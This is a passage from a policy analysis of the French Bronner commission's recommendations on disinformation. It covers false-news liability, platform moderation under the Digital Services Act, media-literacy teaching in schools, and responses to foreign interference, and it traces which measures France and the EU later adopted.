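R18 can be compared with the fast court procedure that Parliament created in 2018 to stop false information during elections. The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises the French government on bills, sets out the limits within which the Constitutional Council approved that procedure. The claim must be plainly false or misleading, which excludes opinions, parody, partial inaccuracies and exaggeration. Its spread must also be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. R18 had none of these limits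 except knowledge of the falsehood, and a single post would have been enough. However, the 2018 procedure lets a judge order removal within 48 hours, which is more drastic than awarding damages later.

### R21 and R22: removals by platforms

Recommendation 21 would have brought the French concept of punishable false news into EU law. The draft DSA already defined illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, and the final regulation kept this definition. The Bronner commission recognised that this might cover false news punishable under Article 27 of the French press law, but it wanted the DSA to mention false news explicitly so that platforms and foreign courts would not argue over how to interpret that law.

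Griffin understood R21 as a duty to delete, throughout the EU, any content that met the conditions of Article 27. The wording is milder than that, since platforms' moderation systems would only have to take such content into account, which could mean a warning label or less visibility. But it is also broader than she thought, because it covers false news "liable to disturb public order" without mentioning bad faith. The commission treated bad faith as essential elsewhere in the chapter, so the omission may be careless drafting. Still, R21 as written would also have affected people who were simply wrong, whereas Article 27 punishes people who knowingly spread falsehoods. R21 would have applied in every member state, including any whose government was quick to see criticism as a threat to order.

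The commission considered the risk of excessive removal. In R7, it asks platforms to analyse users' reports more closely, so that an organised group cannot silence someone by reporting their account en masse. This is a sensible protection against one kind of abuse, but it does not address the legal pressure that R18 and R21 would have created. The Constitutional Council had already treated such pressure as a serious problem in June 2020, when it struck down parts of a law on online hate, partly because they would have encouraged platforms to remove reported posts whether or not these were clearly illegal.

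The commission prefers education as the remedy that least threatens liberty. That is a persuasive reason to start with teaching, but it does not answer the objection to the wording of R18 or R21.

R22 was voluntary, and its panel of experts might have protected some speech, because a platform unsure about a post could have consulted them instead of removing it. But the commission did not say who would choose the experts, and it did not give the person who wrote the post a right to be heard. It was also unclear about whether platforms had to follow the experts' opinion. The chapter calls the opinion advisory, but the recommendation has platforms promise to follow it. In a stronger version, anyone who complained would have to accept the procedure in advance and could not go to court until the experts had finished.

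At the Assemblée nationale hearing, Stéphane Lenormand asked about the risk that such a panel posed to free expression. Bronner never answered the question, and neither does the report. When the chair asked him about regulation at the end, he spoke about Arcom. He thought France absolutely needed such a regulator but doubted that Arcom had the resources, and he mentioned that too much moderation was a risk, as well as too little.

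The European Conservative objected more broadly to arrangements like R22. It noted that the commission relied mostly on incentives and self-regulation, and saw the cooperation between states and private companies as an emerging system of censorship. Although "censorship" is a strong word for a voluntary panel, a measure softer than a law can still give speakers less protection, because when a company removes lawful speech under informal pressure, no judge examines the decision unless someone sues.

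### Where civil-liberties groups stood

The organisations that might have been expected to lead this debate seem to have taken little part in it. The human-rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, Reporters Without Borders and the main journalists' unions do not appear to have published detailed responses to the five proposals.

The commission consulted Christophe Deloire, then secretary general of Reporters Without Borders, though that does not mean he endorsed the result. Its list of people consulted includes four from Facebook and three from Google, but nobody from the LDH, La Quadrature du Net or a journalists' union. The list also includes nobody from the CNCDH, the state's advisory commission on human rights, although Macron's letter had suggested drawing on it. The commission would have benefited from hearing from these organisations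 because it was proposing new liability for speech.

In an April 2026 editorial, LDH president Nathalie Tehio defended the 1881 press law as highly protective of free expression. She opposed moving offences out of it into ordinary criminal law, where judges without special training may decide a case in half an hour. She also called for protection against lawsuits that drain independent media of money and lead to self-censorship. She mentioned neither the Bronner report nor Article 27, but her argument is consistent with R16, which would rely on the old press law rather than a new offence. It is harder to reconcile with R18, which would have opened a new route to court outside that law.

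### What became of R16, R17 and R18

France has left Article 27 unchanged, as the report recommended (R16). In January 2026, the Ministère de la Justice described the same conditions and the same €45,000 fine. Because the recommendation required no action from Parliament, this is weak evidence that the report had any influence.

Parliament has not enacted R18. The ministry's list of civil remedies against false information includes several urgent court procedures but nothing like the proposed liability. R17 does not appear to have become law either, since the ministry mentioned no right for associations to act under Article 27.

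In July 2026 the government introduced a bill on foreign interference in democratic life that took up neither idea. The government's *Étude d’impact* (2026) says the bill would create an urgent procedure for removing false information that harms certain fundamental interests of the nation, extend the 2018 procedure to all elections, and toughen the penalties for false information in elections. The government wrote that existing laws already allow civil and criminal action against people who produce false information, but are too slow to get content taken down. This weakens the case for R18, which would have produced damages long after a story had spread. The Conseil d’Etat doubted that even the new procedure would be fast enough. In *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*, David (2026) reported for the parliamentary channel Public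 Sénat that the Senate was still examining the bill on 20 October 2026 and that senators thought it too weak.

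## What France and the EU did afterwards

Parliament adopted none of the Bronner commission's proposed changes to the law on false news, but France and the EU acted on schools, platforms and foreign interference. Many of their measures resemble the commission's recommendations. This is weak evidence of influence, because the commission took much of its material from people already working on these subjects. It consulted the education minister, the head of Viginum, the director of CLEMI and the president of the broadcasting regulator that became Arcom. The evidence is stronger when a measure began in or after January 2022 and the people behind it credited the report.

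### Schools

In recommendation R27, the commission asked for systematic teaching of critical thinking and media literacy (EMI) from primary school onwards, more teacher training and a larger network of local coordinators. On 24 January 2022, 13 days after Macron received the report, the education ministry published a circular extending EMI to all pupils. It gave teachers a handbook and a guide to running school web radios, and it set up local advisers across the country.

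The circular fits R27 well, but the ministry had begun this work before the commission existed. Serge Barbet, the director of CLEMI, had given the minister a report on strengthening EMI on 1 July 2021. Bronner and the philosopher Elena Pasquinelli coordinated a working group on critical thinking for the ministry's scientific council. The ministry presented a further mission as a complement to Barbet's report and the group's work. The commission also consulted Barbet and Pasquinelli. The circular and R27 therefore probably had common origins.

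At the Assemblée nationale hearing in November 2022, Bronner said he did not want a separate course in critical thinking because he thought pupils were more likely to carry the skill from one subject to another if they met it in many lessons. Under R25, teachers would first report the points in the syllabus where pupils most often go wrong, starting with 11-year-olds in the first year of collège (lower secondary school). Experts would then look for faulty intuitions that these points had in common, and teachers would address them wherever they came up. The syllabus would stay the same, so the main cost would be training teachers. No national map of pupils' difficulties appears to have followed.

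Two deputies, Ballard and Spillebout (2023), soon reached a different conclusion about EMI. In *Mission « flash » sur l’éducation critique aux médias*, a short parliamentary inquiry, they concluded that a subject taught across all the others ends up "everywhere… or nowhere". They had met pupils who had taken several EMI courses and others who had never heard of EMI. Teachers often had to improvise with timetables or give up free time. The deputies wanted a separate subject with compulsory hours from about age nine to the end of secondary school, taught by school librarians with colleagues from other subjects.

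The deputies' proposal conflicts only partly with Bronner's. R27 asked schools to teach both critical thinking and media and information literacy (EMI) systematically, but it reserved no hours for either. The deputies' objection applies to EMI, because pupils can practise critical thinking in a mathematics lesson, but teachers need time set aside to explain how a newsroom or a recommendation algorithm works.

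The inquiry is also the clearest point of contact between the commission and later policy. When the committee's chair, Isabelle Rauch, introduced Bronner, she said that his commission's analysis would feed into the inquiry. Violette Spillebout questioned him about R24 and R26. Yet the deputies' paper of February 2023 does not mention the Bronner report. It credits the idea of making EMI a national cause, which was R26, to an open letter to Macron from APEM, a media education association.

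La Croix's *L’éducation aux médias, grande cause nationale ?* (2023) recalled that the commission had already recommended both teaching media literacy systematically and making it a "grande cause nationale" (national cause). This label lets organisers run charity appeals and broadcast free messages on public radio and television. Pap Ndiaye, then education minister, told APEM he was in favour, but the decision belonged to the prime minister, and the government gave the label to sport in 2024 and to mental health in 2025. Ndiaye refused dedicated teaching hours but promised every collège pupil one activity a year, either a journalist's visit or a trip to a newsroom, which is very little for a subject the commission wanted taught throughout school.

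The largest change came with a new civics syllabus in June 2024. Three senators described it in the Sénat's *Le futur de notre rapport à l’autorité et à la vérité* (2026), a study of trust in authority and information up to 2050. Pupils study media and information from about age seven. In the last three years of collège, schools also set aside up to 18 hours a year for projects on citizenship, media and sustainable development. These projects began in September 2025 and covered all three year groups from September 2026. Even if a school spent every hour on media, pupils would get about half an hour a week. The senators warned that the result depends on the commitment of teachers and head teachers. They also observed that pupils who had been through collège did not remember any media and information education (EMI), although it had officially been on offer since the 1980s. They did not attribute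 the syllabus to the commission.

Nobody seems to have created the interministerial unit that the commission proposed in R24. It would have worked under the prime minister, covered adults as well as pupils, and arranged scientific tests of teaching materials. Ballard and Spillebout asked for an interministerial delegate a year later, and noted that ministries had not renewed their agreements on EMI since 2018. The États généraux de l’information, a national consultation on news that Macron had launched in October 2023, published its report, *Protéger et développer le droit à l’information*, in September 2024. Its steering committee asked for a unit inside the education ministry, with adequate resources, and an evaluation by 2027.

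Two members of the Bronner commission, Frédérick Douzet and Rahaf Harfoush, sat on the consultation's working groups. They could easily have brought ideas from the commission, but the summary of the 2024 proposals does not attribute any of the proposals to it.

### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

The Bronner commission had little time to influence the Digital Services Act. The European Commission had proposed the act in December 2020, and that first draft already contained most of the rules that resemble the Bronner commission's recommendations. The member states agreed their common position in November 2021, seven weeks before Macron received the report. Negotiators reached the final deal in April 2022, while France held the presidency of the Council, and the EU adopted the regulation that October.

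| Recommendation | Nearest rule in the final DSA | In the 2020 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| R3: popularity counts and algorithmic ranking off by default | Very large platforms must offer a feed that does not use profiling; no rule on popularity counts | Yes |
| R14: EU mechanism for information crises | The European Commission can require very large platforms to assess and reduce their part in a crisis | Only voluntary protocols |
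| R19: complaints to Arcom | Users can complain to a national coordinator about breaches of the DSA | Yes |
| R20: data for researchers | Approved researchers can request data from very large platforms | Yes |
| R21: false news named in the law | None | No |
| R22: outside experts on disputed content | Certified bodies can review moderation decisions, but cannot bind the platform | Yes, with binding decisions |
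| R23: shared regulation | Platforms assess their own risks, undergo audits and may sign codes of conduct | Yes |

French ministers presented the DSA as partly their achievement. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Noël Barrot* (2023), the digital minister told deputies that France was a driving force in European digital regulation and called the DSA a small revolution. In his opening statement, he did not say what France had argued for on false news or mention the Bronner commission.

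Under the DSA, users have to find and choose the alternative feed, whereas R3 would have changed what they see by default. That feed cannot use profiling, which means using data about the individual user, but it may still rank posts by overall popularity. It therefore need not reduce the popularity bias that R3 was meant to correct. The États généraux de l'information instead proposed a "pluralism of algorithms", under which people could choose recommendation tools from different suppliers.

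After the report appeared, the crisis mechanism was the only rule in the table that negotiators strengthened in the direction the commission wanted. They did so in the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the invasion explains the change much better than a French advisory report does. The commission had also wanted crisis exercises and better preparation. The European Democracy Shield, an EU initiative of November 2025, comes closer to this. The European Centre for Democratic Resilience began work under it in February 2026, according to *Les zones grises de l'information* (2026), the Sénat's summary of an inquiry into the regulation of online information.

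A law of May 2024 made Arcom France's national coordinator for the DSA. Users could then complain to Arcom, but the law did not create the procedure in R19, under which Arcom could also have ordered a platform to explain quickly what it had done about a false story. A complaint under the DSA has to allege a breach of the regulation, and a single lawful falsehood is not one. The European Commission also has the main responsibility for supervising the largest platforms. The Senate inquiry found that Arcom had no general power over what platforms carry, and recommended giving it at least five more staff for digital work. Bronner had already doubted in 2022 that Arcom had the means.

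The DSA fulfils R20, on researchers' access to data, more fully than any other recommendation. The Bronner commission knew that the draft already included this access, and asked only that the final wording make it work well. Bronner's optimism about this in 2022 was premature. The detailed rules for requesting data that platforms do not publish took effect only in October 2025, and that December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

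In R1, the commission had asked for earmarked funds and posts so that there would be people to study the data. The 2023 budget contained no money for this, as Alexandre Portier had told Bronner, and no dedicated national programme appears to have followed. One of the best new measurements came from SIMODS, a project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback with European partners. The senators reported its finding that around a quarter of posts on TikTok were misleading and that accounts spreading misinformation gained extra visibility. SIMODS searched for posts on subjects that attract falsehoods, such as health and the war in Ukraine, so its figure is not the share of misleading posts in everything people see. It therefore does not contradict the low exposure in the commission's French panel.

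The EU did not adopt R21. The DSA's articles require very large platforms to reduce "systemic risks" to public debate, elections and public security. These risks can include lawful falsehoods, but the articles do not mention false news or disinformation. The word "disinformation" appears only in the introductory recitals. This omission avoids the main free-speech problem with R21, but it leaves platforms and regulators unsure what they have to tackle. The inquiry's senators wanted a reform that would define disinformation.

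The DSA replaces the expert panel in R22 with certified bodies that settle disputes after a platform has decided. These bodies handle all kinds of content, and both the author of a post and the person who reported it can use them. This gives the author the hearing that R22 did not guarantee, but a platform that is unsure about a post has no outside expert to consult before removing it.

The DSA resembles R23 only in part. The commission wanted regulators to set principles, "co-regulators" to turn them into standards, and the regulators to check how well platforms applied them. The DSA leaves the first risk assessment to the platforms. In the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde sur l'information et l'éducation à l'ère du numérique* (2023), Christophe Deloire of Reporters Without Borders compared this to asking Monsanto to assess the health risks of its own weedkiller, glyphosate. His comparison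 leaves out the DSA's independent audits and fines of up to 6% of turnover, but it is still partly fair because the platforms choose and pay their auditors.

The EU's 2018 code of practice on disinformation is the closest equivalent to R23's shared standards. Since July 2025, regulators have been able to hold signatories to it under the DSA, but platforms can still decline to sign, and Twitter, now X, left in 2023. The Sénat's inquiry cited a finding by European fact-checkers that platforms were retreating from their transparency obligations.

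### Foreign interference

The government had created Viginum by decree in July 2021, before Macron appointed the commission, and placed it within the secretariat for defence and national security, which answers to the prime minister. A second decree, in December 2021, allowed it to collect public data from platforms. The commission treated Viginum as already established, and its recommendations R10 to R13 proposed measures to complement it.

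In recommendation R10, the Bronner report asked the state to pool data on past campaigns against French elections and to arrange a rapid response with platforms and academics. In November 2022, deputies asked Bronner whether foreign states had interfered in that year's elections. He answered cautiously that those states had been more absorbed by the war in Ukraine, and referred the deputies to Douzet.

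Viginum later began publishing detailed accounts of its findings. In June 2023 it exposed a Russian campaign that had copied the websites of French newspapers, and in February 2024 it exposed a network of pro-Russian sites that it called Portal Kombat. Such reports let outsiders examine the evidence, which serves part of R10's purpose. For the municipal elections of March 2026, Viginum worked alongside a network for coordinating and protecting elections, and the inquiry's senators judged that the two had shown a real ability to detect foreign threats. The arrangement resembles R10, but the senators did not trace it to the commission.

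In R11, the commission proposed adapting OpenCTI, open-source software for sharing intelligence on cyberattacks, so that the government, researchers, platforms and journalists could exchange data on disinformation. This would require building the missing modules and agreeing rules with the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The deputy Maxime Minot asked who would count as a "trusted" partner, and Bronner told the committee that foreign interference was outside his field. Minot's question matters because a journalist who relies on the state for data may find it harder to challenge the state's conclusions. It is unclear whether France ever adapted OpenCTI in this way.

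It is also unclear what happened to recommendation R13. The armed forces ministry had published a doctrine for online influence operations in October 2021, and the commission wanted the ministry's ethics committee to examine the audiences, methods and stories of such operations. Douzet already sat on that committee, so the request would have been easy to make.

R12 asked for a single interministerial system covering both cyberattacks and information risks. The government took a step towards this in February 2026, with a national strategy against information manipulation for 2026 to 2030. But the Sénat's foresight study criticised the strategy for concentrating on foreign interference. The study called for a strategy that also covered disinformation from within France, with plans for each ministry like the January 2026 plan on health disinformation, and suggested that the government's information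 service coordinate them.

### The gaps that officials described in 2026

The senators leading the inquiry were also worried about domestic manipulation. Viginum cannot deal with it, and the senators found that the state largely depended on the goodwill of platforms. They proposed an independent observatory, in time for the next presidential election. The commission had proposed nothing like it. Associations and researchers would supply the observatory with information. Its independence would matter, because a government service that monitored citizens' political claims during a campaign would be much harder to justify than one that looks for foreign operations.

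The senators on the inquiry wanted to make companies disclose which sites carry their advertisements, let advertisers exclude disinformation sites, and make such exclusion a condition of public bodies' advertising purchases. The Bronner commission had described the advertising problem in detail and, in R8, had encouraged advertisers to exclude such sites and urged public bodies to set an example. The senators' summary does not mention R8, but their proposal suggests that encouragement had not been enough.

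The foresight study went further than the commission on the liability of platforms. It called for a second DSA under which courts could punish a platform that had artificially amplified a false story with serious consequences. It objected that the present regulation sets no deadline for dealing with reported content, so an illegal post could stay up for a month, and that some of the "trusted flaggers" who report such posts take money from the platforms they monitor. It also anticipated growing American pressure to weaken the existing rules. The Académie des technologies (2026) likewise called for effective and stronger regulation of platforms. Bronner was a member of the academy when he chaired the commission, so its agreement with him is not independent support.

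The senators cited the commission by name on adult education, which it had "already" recommended in R29. They proposed an official website with videos on common reasoning errors, along with regular warnings in the press. They had heard that people over 65 share seven times as much false information as those aged 18 to 29. Andrew Guess and colleagues found nearly the same ratio among American Facebook users in 2016. If the senators' figure comes from that study, it may not describe France today.
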